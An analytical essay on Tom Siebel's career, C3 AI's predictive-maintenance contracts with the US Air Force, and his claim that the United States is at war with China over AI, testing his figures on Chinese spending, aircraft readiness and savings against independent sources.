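# Tom Siebel on US-China AI competition and national security

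## Tom Siebel, C3 AI and the first Pentagon contract

Thomas M. Siebel is an American software entrepreneur and the founder, chairman and chief executive of C3 AI, a company in Redwood City, California, that sells artificial intelligence software to large companies and government agencies. Since at least 2018 he has argued in public that the United States is at war with China over AI and must not lose. One of his customers is the Pentagon, or US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Selling the military AI he argues for doesn't make him wrong, but his career and product are relevant to how much weight to give his word.

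### From databases to the power grid

Siebel earned a bachelor's degree in history, then an MBA and a master's in computer science, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In a filmed conversation with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he recalled that his graduate research was on relational databases, which store information in linked tables and were then still only a theory. Oracle was trying to turn the theory into a product. By his account, the company had 20 or 30 people when he joined in the early 1980s.

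At Oracle, Siebel became interested in software that helps salespeople keep track of customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, "had no interest", Siebel said in a magazine interview republished by C3 AI, *Valley veteran Tom Siebel aims for a three-peat with AI* (2020). In 1993 Siebel and Pat House founded Siebel Systems to sell such software. The company grew to about $2 billion a year in sales and, in the judgement of SiliconANGLE (2023), practically defined its market. Oracle agreed in 2005 to buy it for about $5.8 billion and completed the purchase in January 2006.

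Siebel founded C3 in 2009, though some accounts give 2011, probably because the company changed direction about then. The C stood for carbon, since the first plan was to help companies manage their carbon footprints. C3 soon settled on electric utilities, which were installing smart meters and grid sensors and had more data than they could use. Greentech Media's *C3 Energy* described a study, commissioned by C3, of ten of the biggest American utilities. The study put the possible gain from C3's approach at $12 billion a year. By then Rice was on the board, along with Spencer Abraham, a former energy secretary.

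Siebel made a good part of his later argument about military AI while he was still talking about electricity: China is ahead, American institutions are slow, and the remedy includes buying software of the kind he sells. In *The Power of the Smart Grid*, his written testimony to a House committee in March 2015, Siebel (2015) put the benefit of modern grid software at up to $300 per meter per year and complained that outdated state rules on electricity rates stood in the way. He wanted regulators to let utilities recover the cost of cloud software licences from their customers, a change that stood to benefit sellers of grid software. Power Magazine's *U.S. Lagging in Efforts to Automate the Grid* reported that he also told a Department of Energy summit that the United States ranked around "100th place" in automating its grid and that China led the world. He again suspected American regulation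 was the cause, and his tone in these early statements was exasperated rather than martial.

The company changed its name as its market changed. C3 Energy became C3 IoT in 2016, after the "internet of things", the industry's term for machines that report data over a network. It later became C3.ai, which it now writes as C3 AI. The work changed less than the names suggest. A utility's transformers, an oil company's pumps and an air force's engines all produce records that software can search for signs of trouble. In the 2020 interview, Siebel said "predictive analytics" was perhaps a more accurate term for what people were calling AI.

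### What C3 AI sells

C3 AI calls its product Enterprise AI, meaning software that applies machine learning to the operations of a large organisation, such as maintenance, logistics or inventory. Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC* explained that the company builds applications for companies and governments and also sells a development platform to those that would rather build their own. Fortune (2024) named the oil company Shell and the energy company Baker Hughes among C3 AI's largest private customers. The company's sales pitch is based on how hard this work is to do well. Siebel said that nine in ten companies that try to install AI software fail, according to Kahn (2020) in *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future*.

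The application that brought C3 to the Pentagon was predictive maintenance, which uses data about a machine to forecast which part will fail so that a mechanic can replace it first. Otherwise, an airline or air force can replace a part after it breaks, or on a fixed schedule whether or not it is worn. The software learns from past cases which readings or log entries tended to come before a failure, then checks for the same pattern in machines in service. It produces a warning, and a person decides what to do. Engineers call this design a human in the loop, and Siebel has said that he will always build systems that way.

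For this work, C3 AI rents frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems, and builds on top of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train such models themselves, which requires enormous spending on computing power. C3 AI's newest product, C3 Code, lets a user describe a business problem in ordinary English, then designs, tests and installs an application to solve it. According to C3 AI's *C3 Code FAQs* (2026), customers can run it on Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, Llama or any other capable model. The company says "the moat is not the model". It claims to add a connection to the customer's own data, controls over who may see what, and more than 40 packaged applications built up over a decade of industrial work.

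The same document includes odd evidence of the product's quality. C3 AI asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to compare C3 Code with its rivals, and Claude gave C3 Code 9.2 out of 10, against 7.7 for Palantir, 6.0 for OpenAI's Codex and 5.2 for Anthropic's own Claude Code. Claude worked from product documentation and other published material and did not run the products side by side, so the scores mostly measure how well each company describes itself. Siebel has nonetheless staked the company on C3 Code. On an earnings call on 2 December 2026, he called the shift to C3 Code the most important change to the business model since he founded the company, and said of the product, "It is what C3 AI sells", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026).

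Siebel sells AI applications and has spent years watching big organisations try, and often fail, to use machine learning, so he can speak from experience about applying it. But he doesn't train frontier models, and his work gives him no special insight into how good the Chinese ones are. This distinction matters when weighing his views on China, because a country could lead in building models and lag in using them, or the reverse.

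### The Chinese delegations

Siebel's account of how he came to work for the Pentagon begins with China. The fullest version appeared in April 2019 in C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology. Chinese officials first visited him in 2011, and delegations of mayors and senior leaders returned in each of the next three years. They wanted C3's help with a $250 billion programme to change how China distributes and uses electricity. Rice, he recalled, told him to "run, don't walk", evidently meaning away. He turned the visitors down and says he bluntly explained that he was in the business of developing intellectual property, while they were in the business of "massive, state-sanctioned intellectual property theft". He could not see a business model that worked for both.

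The account of the visits, including Rice's advice, rests on Siebel's word. C4ISRNET quoted no Chinese official or other witness. The story is plausible, since China was spending heavily on its grid, C3 sold grid software, and Rice was on C3's board. But Siebel told it in a February 2019 interview, a few months after C3 had sent the Pentagon an unsolicited proposal to cover the entire Air Force fleet, and having refused the Chinese government would make C3 more attractive to the American government as a supplier.

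The project the Chinese delegations offered Siebel was an electricity grid, and C3 in 2011 was an energy software company. C4ISRNET described the visits as an attempt to recruit him for artificial intelligence projects. It suggested, while allowing that this might be unfair, that China was at least four years ahead of the United States in how it thought about AI, based on the gap between the first Chinese visit and the first Pentagon one. But China's interest in grid software is little evidence of its plans for military AI, and the visits by themselves can't support a claim about who was ahead.

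The refusal became a policy. In the 2020 interview, Siebel said C3 AI does business around the world "but we refuse to do business in China", though he saw plenty of opportunities there. One reason was theft of intellectual property, which he had also cited to C4ISRNET and which appears in C3 AI's summary of his appearance on CNBC. The other was that customers in China would use the technology in ways he considered unethical, and in 2020 he presented this reason as the moral imperative. The policy was a change for Siebel, who had done business with Chinese companies at both Oracle and Siebel Systems. If the opportunities were as large as he says, it has cost C3 AI substantial revenue, though nobody has estimated how much, and that counts in favour of his sincerity.

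### The Defense Innovation Unit and the ninety days

C3's founders had not expected to do national security work in the company's first years. The opening came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology quickly. Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, founded it in Silicon Valley in 2015 as DIUx, with the x standing for "experimental". He reasoned that the technology for future wars would not all come from the established defence contractors around Washington, so the Pentagon had to win over companies that had never bid for its work. The office's funding was tiny by Pentagon standards, at $30 million in 2016 and $10 million in 2017. Local industry sources told C4ISRNET that its staff at first practised "tech tourism", touring start-ups and asking what the technology might mean for the military but buying nothing.

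According to C4ISRNET, Pentagon representatives contacted Siebel in 2015, shortly after the office opened, and signed a contract with him 90 days later. Records from the time suggest that this happened in 2017. The Army's contracting office at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey awarded C3 IoT about $4.2 million on 26 September 2017, according to the federal notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Predictive Maintenance* (2017). On 1 November, C3 AI (2017) announced that DIUx had selected it for a multi-year agreement on predictive maintenance. AIwire's *DoD Picks C3 IoT's Predictive Platform for U.S. Air Force* (2017) reported that Ed Abbo, then the company's president, told a reporter that week that the process had taken 90 days from first contact to contract. Counting back from the September award, that would put first contact at the end of June 2017.

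The award notice doesn't mention DIUx or any aircraft, so linking it to the announced contract is an inference, though the company, subject and date all fit. An earlier contract from 2015 may exist, but no sign of one has turned up. Pentagon staff probably did visit Siebel in 2015 with little result (this was the tech tourism period), and the ninety days probably began two years later, when DIUx started seriously looking for a supplier. Signing a contract ninety days after the first meeting would reflect well on DIU, but if the first meeting was in 2015, the process took more than two years, which is closer to the slow Pentagon that Siebel complains about elsewhere.

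Abbo also told AIwire why he thought C3 had won. He said rival vendors offered condition-based maintenance, which responds to a part's current condition, while C3 offered to forecast failures. C3 proposed to send five to ten people for six months, whereas a typical services contract would involve 50 to 100. He said DIUx had "cast a wide net", but neither he nor the Pentagon named the competing companies, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

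The agreement started with two aircraft, the F-16 fighter and the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane that the Air Force uses for surveillance and command. C3 had no sensor telemetry from the E-3, so it worked from messy maintenance logs, pilots' logs and records that might include oil inspections. The company used language-processing software to extract usable facts from these texts, stored the results on a secure government section of Amazon's cloud, and looked for entries associated with later breakdowns. Most entries were no help. Siebel told C4ISRNET that a temperature reading doesn't mean much, but a high one might. The application was live within six months, and DIU later credited it with cutting unscheduled maintenance on the aircraft by as much as 28 percent. Siebel has based much of his case for military AI on that project.

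### Changes at the top, 2020 to 2026

Siebel took C3 AI public on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2020, under the ticker AI. He ran the company until 2025, when an autoimmune disease badly damaged his sight. He disclosed the illness that July in C3 AI's *Tom Siebel and the Board Initiate Search for Successor CEO*. C3 AI (2025) appointed Stephen Ehikian chief executive from 1 September, and Siebel stayed on as executive chairman. Ehikian had sold two software companies to Salesforce and had most recently been acting head of the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying. Nextgov/FCW's *Ehikian takes tech industry post at C3 AI following GSA departure* described him as an architect of the Trump administration's reforms to federal purchasing.

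Ehikian's tenure as CEO lasted eight months. Constellation Research's *C3.ai's Siebel returns as CEO* reports that C3 AI cut 26 percent of its workforce and released C3 Code during that time. On 8 May 2026 Siebel took the job back and Ehikian became president, reporting to him. "While my vision remains impaired, it is improving," Siebel said in the announcement from C3 AI (2026). He returned a week after the company's fiscal 2026 ended on 30 April. Bookings, the value of orders signed, were lower than expected in the final quarter of that year.

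Siebel's argument over these years raises three questions. The first is whether he is right that the United States and China are already engaged in "non-kinetic warfare", his phrase for conflict without physical force, in which he includes AI and cyber operations. The second is whether faster adoption of software like his would bring the readiness he promises. Aircraft availability, the share of a fleet fit to fly on a given day, would test this, and the Air Force's closest official measure of it is the mission-capable rate. The third is what the argument did for C3 AI. Answering that requires distinguishing a contract's ceiling, the most an agency may spend, from what the agency actually spends, which can be far less.

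## The claim that the United States and China are at war over AI

Siebel has made his case about China in television, magazine and podcast interviews, usually a few sentences at a time. The two fullest versions date from 2020. One is the July magazine interview that C3 AI republished. The other is a podcast episode, Modern CTO's *Tomas Siebel*, which he recorded shortly before that November's presidential election. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

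1. Whichever country leads in AI will dominate the world. Siebel takes this from Vladimir Putin, who he said in July 2020 had predicted that "whoever wins the war on AI dominates the world". "Putin is right," he told the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, according to Hohensee, in *Tom Siebel’s Warning to the World*.
2. Only the United States or China can win. "It's not going to be Russia," he said on the podcast.
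3. The contest is "the ultimate test of two political philosophies" (July 2020). In China a state planning commission sets the direction and everyone follows. In the West, research happens in "garages in Palo Alto and storefronts in the Bronx".
4. China has the advantage in money, access to data, discipline and freedom from ethical limits. "This lack of constraint gives them an advantage," he said on the podcast.
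5. AI therefore "needs to be much, much more central to our political agenda" (also on the podcast). Siebel wanted a leader to set a national goal, as Kennedy did with the moon landing, though he thought entrepreneurs and scientists could pursue it without federal money. That December, Kahn reported, he urged the incoming Biden administration to put more resources into military and intelligence AI.

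Most of Siebel's argument doesn't depend on his talk of world domination. If a large lead in AI would give a country a military advantage that its rival couldn't quickly make up, and China is close enough to gain such a lead, then AI deserves a president's attention regardless of Putin's view.

Putin told Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Siebel's paraphrase is fair, except that he added the reference to war. Putin also said that nobody should hold a monopoly on the technology and promised that Russia would share what it learned. That promise may be unreliable, but he was encouraging students and offered no evidence for his prediction. The quotation shows little more than that a rival leader values AI.

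Siebel's other authority is Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China. Siebel cites his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) as predicting a Chinese victory. Lee did expect China to catch up or pull ahead in several kinds of AI, but he scored the two countries separately for each kind. In "business AI", which uses company records to make predictions and is roughly what C3 AI sells, he put the United States ahead by 90 to 10 and expected it to lead by 70 to 30 five years later. Lee also argued against thinking of AI as an arms race.

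The argument also draws partly on Siebel's view of business. In his 2019 book *Digital Transformation*, he warns companies to adopt AI and related technologies or die. On the podcast he said that 52 percent of the Fortune 500 had disappeared in twenty years, and he named defence and intelligence among the sectors facing the same pressure. The comparison is limited, because a company that falls behind can go out of business, while plenty of countries have come second in an important technology and remained rich and safe.

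### What Siebel means by war

Siebel has used the word "war" for years. On CNN International in October 2018, he said that the United States was ahead in AI but that what was going on with China was "absolute open warfare". On CNBC, probably in April 2019, he called it "a war you do not want to lose". In Yahoo Finance's *'We Are at War with China' Over Cyber Technology, Says Tom Siebel* (2019), published that August, he told investors to watch AI instead of the trade war. His wording was more exact by October, when he described a "non-kinetic war over AI", according to the summary of Technovation's *C3.ai CEO Tom Siebel* (2019). "Make no mistake, we're at war with China in artificial intelligence," he told Kahn in December 2020, hours after C3 AI's shares began trading.

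Around 2024, Siebel told Runtime that "an AI war is something that we do not want to lose" while explaining why defence and intelligence agencies were buying his software. A New York Stock Exchange podcast, *The AI Cold War*, probably dates from the same period, though he may not have chosen the title.

Siebel made few, if any, public statements about China in 2025 and 2026. In his long conversation with Rice for the Hoover Institution in early 2026, neither of them mentioned the country. Siebel said that AI changes "the way we conduct war" and that America's greatest days were still to come. The remarks that 24/7 Wall St. quoted from the December 2026 earnings call were about C3 Code. His illness and his break from running the company may explain why he said so little about China, and nothing suggests that he has changed his mind. Still, his argument dates from 2018 to 2024.

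In the July 2020 interview, Siebel applied the word "war" to AI, state-sponsored hacking, the telecoms company Huawei, the video app TikTok and China's expansion in the South China Sea. Some of these are hostile acts in a fairly literal sense. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea had no legal basis, and China has continued to enforce the claim with ships. Events since 2020 have strengthened Siebel's case on hacking. American security agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got inside the networks of American energy, water and transport operators so that they could cause disruption in a crisis, which can fairly be called preparation for war.

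Other examples Siebel gave are weaker. He said that if Huawei owned the 5G network, China would have a copy of "every communication that takes place in the world". Phone companies own those networks and buy equipment from Huawei, and encryption protects much of the traffic. The risk of spying was real, and Britain had decided that same month to remove Huawei from its 5G network. But the Chinese hackers who reached Americans' call records and some private conversations, as the FBI confirmed in November 2024, did so by breaking into American phone companies. Siebel also said on the podcast that foreign agents, including China's, used social media to get opposing groups to rally at the same place and time, but Russian agents were behind the best-documented case, in Houston in 2016.

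None of this makes AI research itself a war. Training a better model in Hangzhou is not an act against the United States in the way that hacking an American water company is. Siebel's use of "war" here is figurative, and it leaves unclear what losing would involve. He usually says only that the story "will not end well". He comes closest to an answer late in the podcast, where he says it might take an actual war to bring Americans back together. He hopes that when it comes the country will not already "have been rolled in AI", space technology, autonomous vehicles and cryptology. On this reading, the AI contest is preparation for a possible war, and losing it means entering that war with worse weapons. This claim is clearer and easier to defend than the claim that the war has begun.

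### Chinese spending, models and military use

On the podcast Siebel said that China was spending as much as $60 billion that year on AI research, then changed the figure to $70 billion a few sentences later. He gave no source for either number. The higher one may come from the Air Force, which was his customer. Its intelligence chief, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, forecast in 2018 that Chinese spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020.

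The best independent estimate from the period is much lower. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the Chinese government spent between about $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that range, but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year. Their estimate excludes private companies and covers an earlier year, so it doesn't strictly refute Siebel. But he described the $70 billion as money the state hands out, and as a figure for state research spending it was probably too high by a factor of seven or more. By the Runtime interview, he said only that China was "investing billions", which is consistent with the CSET estimate.

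Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Chinese government funds would narrow that gap but are unlikely to close it. Siebel's list of Chinese advantages also leaves out computing power, which is very important for training large models. The United States has restricted China's access to it since October 2022 through export controls on advanced chips.

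Siebel was right, though, that the Chinese would be good at AI. In July 2020 he said that they "will make advances", and on the podcast he called them well educated, hard-working and "capable of succeeding". The same Stanford report compared the best American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard where users choose between anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. By late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, but the best Chinese ones were only months behind.

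The way China caught up fits less well with Siebel's idea of a contest between political systems. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, grew out of a privately owned hedge fund in Hangzhou. That origin is closer to Siebel's garage in Palo Alto than to a ministry where everybody "operates in lockstep". The American government also subsidises chip factories and decides which chips companies may sell abroad. Both countries mix state direction with private competition, so neither country's success would show that central planning or free markets work.

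Having good models also doesn't mean China's military can use them. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts complained of trouble collecting and managing military data, weak networks and sensors, and difficulty testing AI systems well enough to trust them. The complaint about data undercuts one of Siebel's main points. The records the Chinese state can demand from Chinese shopping and payment apps are of little use for training a missile-defence system, and China has little recent combat data because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

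The articles Bresnick read warrant some caution, because they are now several years old and military experts everywhere have an incentive to describe their own side as behind. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou went through nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many newer private companies and universities winning military work alongside the big state-owned contractors. So the Chinese military is trying to fix the problem, much as the Pentagon tried to with DIU.

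### Ethics as a handicap

Siebel says that the West's moral limits help China, and his main example is autonomous weapons. On the podcast he said that Western militaries avoid letting "the machine" pull the trigger, and that he agreed with them. He predicted that China would build such weapons and that they would work very well most of the time. But he said they would sometimes make a mistake and kill thousands or even millions of people, and the government would cover it up.

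C3 AI supplies the military on condition that a human stays in the loop, and Siebel told Runtime that he had turned down two requests from the American government. The first came from the undersecretary of one of the armed services, who wanted an AI system to decide whom to assign and promote among about a million and a half people, including reservists and retired veterans. Siebel replied that C3 AI could build it but wouldn't, and advised the service not to build it either. He explained that past promotions reflect past prejudice, so the answer would always be "white, male, went to West Point". The second came from someone he described as almost as senior as anyone in government, who asked whether his software could "identify extremists in the US population". Siebel said he was the wrong person to ask, and he suspects that the next vendor agreed to do it.

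He named neither official, so both stories rest on his word. They are at least consistent with the 2020 podcast, in which he had already listed promotions and criminal justice as areas where biased data makes AI dangerous.

C3 AI's refusal of these two requests does not really conflict with the claim that restraint is a handicap. A promotion system that favours the wrong officers would make an army worse, and a list of domestic extremists would do nothing to deter China. Refusing the requests may have lost C3 AI some sales, but it did not weaken the United States in a contest with China.

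Human control is hardest to justify for weapons, because a ship that waits for a person to decide could be lost to a swarm of drones or a fast missile. Siebel accepts that China would gain from removing the person and says that losing to China would be a disaster, but he still wants a person to decide. These views are consistent if some things are worse than a military disadvantage. But he hasn't said how large a disadvantage he would accept, and a reader who believed his warnings about losing might well conclude that weapons should act without waiting for a person.

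Siebel could ease the problem by giving up some of his factual claims. The American limit is looser than he suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. China has also endorsed some limits. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some of what Siebel calls an ethical handicap is ordinary quality control, because a weapon that occasionally kills thousands of the wrong people is a danger to the army that fields it. Bresnick's Chinese experts were worried about trusting such systems.

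Unlike many people who warn about China, Siebel has not used the threat to argue against regulation. "If government does not regulate, we will be sorry," he said in October 2020 (Moore, 2020, *This A.I. CEO says if governments don’t regulate technology, we will live*). Military action was among the uses of AI that worried him. He told Runtime that no agency could inspect algorithms, because there would be millions of them and even their makers don't understand how they work. He preferred laws against particular harmful uses of data.

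Siebel's sharper complaint is with other technology companies. Hohensee reported that he questioned why some American firms would work on AI with China but not with the Pentagon. Google fits this description. It opened an AI research centre in Beijing in 2017 and withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after employees protested in 2018. Siebel had a point about consistency, though a civilian research office and a military contract raise different objections.

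### The bet on a Chinese collapse

In the July 2020 interview in which he said the United States was at war with China, Siebel also bet that the Chinese system "crumbles under its own weight like the Soviet Union did". He said Xi was "on very shaky ground" because the regime needed economic growth and didn't have it, and because Xi's rivals were waiting to take him out. On the podcast a few months later, he said the Chinese were thinking in cycles of perhaps a hundred years and that "we need to be afraid".

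Siebel's reasons for fearing China are hard to reconcile with his reasons for expecting it to fail. If central direction gives China the money and discipline to win in AI, it is odd to expect central direction to bring the country down soon. A country can still fear a rival that it expects to fail. American governments did so for decades with the Soviet Union, which was dangerous until nearly the end, and a government in trouble at home may take more risks abroad.

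The bet on a collapse has gone badly so far. China's economy shrank in early 2020 but grew about 2 percent over the year, while the American economy contracted. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. A collapse could still come, but six years later there is little sign of one, and American policymakers would be wise to assume that China will remain a capable competitor.

### The case against a race

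Critics of the race framing can accept that China is capable and often hostile. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), argued that talk of a race is dangerous. A government that thinks it must win has a reason to skimp on safety, stop sharing research and see every rival project as a threat. The other government notices and does the same. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made a similar argument about the military in *Killer Apps* (2019). He argued that armed forces afraid of coming second may field unreliable AI systems, and that an accident between two nuclear powers could be worse than falling behind.

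They can add that AI is not a race, because a technology with thousands of uses has no finishing line. In the Hoover Institution conversation, Siebel himself described uses that would help a Chinese farmer without harming Americans. He imagined people everywhere, from the Gobi Desert to the Serengeti, asking a phone in their own language how to drill a well or handle a difficult birth, and he predicted "productivity and prosperity" on an unimaginable scale.

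Siebel could reply that farming and missiles are different matters. Both countries can get richer from AI while each tries to keep a military edge, and China set its goal for 2030 regardless of whether American executives called the competition a war. Softer language in Washington would not remove the hackers from the water companies' networks. Rivalry also does not rule out agreements on safety, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while aiming them at each other.

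This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the rivalry is a misunderstanding. It is a weaker answer to Scharre, whose worry about rushed weapons gets stronger as the rivalry intensifies. Siebel's insistence on a human in the loop is a partial response, and it would be stronger if he said that the human should stay in the loop even when China appears to be winning.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers Siebel better support than Putin does. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented it. On that view, the United States could keep the best models and still fall behind if China's factories and armed forces made better use of slightly worse ones.

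## Military readiness and the call for faster adoption

Siebel mostly advises the Pentagon to use AI quickly and widely, which is close to what Ding recommends. He wants more money for military and intelligence AI and a different way of buying it. In 2019 he complained to C4ISRNET about requests for proposals, in which an agency lists its requirements and invites bids. He said they let companies like Lockheed Martin "line up at the trough" for projects that cost billions and last for years. He would rather the Pentagon "make little experiments" and expand the ones that work.

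Siebel also wants more technology companies to take defence and intelligence work. According to C3 AI, he said on CNBC that federal spending had built many Silicon Valley companies that were now reluctant to help. He praised the leaders of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, who had kept selling to the government when employees objected.

An experiment small enough to start quickly is often too small to attract the companies Siebel has in mind, unless they can expect a large order if it succeeds. Kara Frederick, then at the Center for a New American Security, told C4ISRNET that contracts worth a few million dollars would not make government work worthwhile for some of these companies, though tens of millions might.

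Siebel dismissed Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI experiment, as "a silly little trivial prototype". The project began in 2017 and used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. It became famous when Google withdrew. In *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation*, Cukor (2026), the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, argued that it worked because senior leaders fought for it and changed how people did their jobs, rather than adding software to old routines. Cukor now runs an AI firm and has his own reasons to praise Maven, but later events support his view. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of the project, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Even if the early software was as slight as Siebel thought, Maven started small and grew, which is the approach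 he recommends.

### The E-3 Sentry project

Siebel's best evidence for small experiments is the work his company, C3, did on the E-3 Sentry radar plane. The Air Force had about 40 of these planes, and the design dated from 1958. C3 built its prediction algorithms from warning signs it found in the written logs, such as low pressure, then put the algorithms into an application and trained people to use it.

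Siebel said the six-month project cost "a couple million bucks", a fraction of what the Air Force would spend drafting a request for proposals and judging the bids. The price is believable because the $4.2 million award of September 2017 apparently covered both the E-3 and the F-16.

DIU's figure of up to 28 percent fewer unscheduled maintenance events would be an excellent return on that money. But it is a count of breakdowns, and readiness depends on how long aircraft are out of service, which may be an hour for one breakdown and a month for another. "Up to" also means 28 percent was the best result, and six months is a short trial. It isn't clear whether mechanics prevented those failures or the software would have predicted them in old records.

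Suppose that 30 of every 100 aircraft are out of service, all because of unexpected breakdowns. If 28 percent fewer breakdowns meant 28 percent less time out of service, about 8 of those aircraft would return, raising availability from 70 to 78.4 percent and the number of available aircraft by 12 percent. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because aircraft are also out of service for inspections, upgrades and overhauls. It could be larger if the software prevented the breakdowns that take longest to repair.

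### Forty percent, 25 percent and $15 billion

After the E-3, C3 completed a similar project on the C-5 Galaxy, a large cargo plane, again in six months. The Pentagon then awarded it work on the F-15, F-16, F-18 and F-35 fighters. In late 2018 C3 made its unsolicited proposal to put the entire Air Force fleet on its system. Siebel told C4ISRNET that the staff of Heather Wilson, then secretary of the Air Force, estimated that this could increase aircraft availability by 40 percent, and he compared the gain with the price of buying new F-35s. C4ISRNET could not confirm the figure, and Air Force officials declined to discuss the proposal.

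A 40 percent increase in available aircraft is hard to believe for the whole fleet. C4ISRNET reported that about 30 percent of Air Force aircraft could not deploy on a given day. A 40 percent increase would raise availability from 70 to 98 percent, leaving 2 percent of the fleet for all inspections, overhauls, upgrades and repairs. The Air Force has historically considered rates of 75 to 80 percent acceptable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. Wilson's staff may have had only the worst-performing aircraft in mind. For a type with half its planes available, the same increase could in principle raise availability to 70 percent.

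In his Runtime interview, around 2024, Siebel gave a lower number, saying that with one of C3 AI's systems "we can get 25% more aircraft in the air" on any given day. From the same 70 percent, that would give 87.5 percent, still well above what the Air Force has usually managed. It is more reasonable as a goal for a fleet that has fallen below 70 percent, but Siebel presented it as something the system could already do. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Air Force $450M AI Contract*, a 2025 technology news article on C3 AI's extended Air Force contract, described a gain of "up to 25%" as an aim.

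DIU also estimated that the Pentagon could save $15 billion a year by extending the approach to all its aircraft. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons, including ships and tanks, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DIU's estimated saving is about a sixth of that spending.

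The armed services reported much smaller savings to GAO. Air Force officials estimated that predictive maintenance on ten B-1 bombers saved $5 million in two years, or $250,000 per aircraft per year. For eight C-5s, they estimated savings of $1.2 million in a little under two years, or roughly $75,000 per aircraft per year. The Navy estimated that it had saved $110 million on about 400 aircraft since 2019, or around $90,000 per aircraft per year.

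DIU's estimate of $15 billion in yearly savings looks several times too high. The American military has about 13,000 aircraft. Saving as much on every aircraft as on the B-1, which had the highest rate among the early projects, would total about $3.3 billion a year. Reaching $15 billion would require saving more than $1.1 million per aircraft. Savings could grow because the early projects covered only some of the parts on each aircraft, but the B-1 is unusually expensive to keep flying, and most of the 13,000 are smaller and cheaper.

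### Readiness since the proposal

The Air Force eventually adopted something like Siebel's proposal. Since 2020, C3 AI has worked with the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office on the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. In 2023 the Air Force made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance, as Hardin announced in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. PANDA monitors 3,110 aircraft of 16 types, according to C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI*. That is about three-fifths of the fleet.

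For most of these aircraft, PANDA uses maintenance history to estimate how many flying hours a part will last. On the B-1B, the C-5 and the KC-135 tanker, it also uses sensor data. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* explains the method for the B-1B, which started with records from 5,000 flights. A model trained on healthy aircraft predicts each sensor's reading from the readings of the sensors around it. If the actual reading differs, something may be wearing out. C3 AI reports hundreds of detected failures and 92 percent accuracy for the "alerts scored". That rate doesn't count the failures that PANDA missed, and C3 AI gives no figure for availability.

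The official measure of aircraft readiness, the mission capable rate, has fallen. An aircraft is "mission capable" if it can perform at least one of its main missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the average rate across Air Force aircraft types fell from 71.24 percent in fiscal 2022 to 69.92 percent in 2023 and 67.15 percent in 2024, the lowest in at least a decade. That average counts every type equally, regardless of fleet size. When Defense News weighted the types by size, the 2024 rate was 62 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025). The rate for the E-3, where C3's Pentagon work began, was down to 55.68 percent. The F-35's rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

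Readiness might have fallen further without PANDA. But for PANDA to have put 25 percent more aircraft in the air across the fleet, the 2024 average without it would have had to be about 54 percent. A little evidence suggests that PANDA helped. The B-1B and C-5, which both had PANDA's sensor models by the end of 2023, improved slightly in 2024, while the fleet average fell and the B-2 and B-52 bombers got slightly worse. However, the B-1B gained no more than about 1.5 points, and the C-5 rose only from 46 to 48.6 percent, during a separate Air Force push to raise it to 55.

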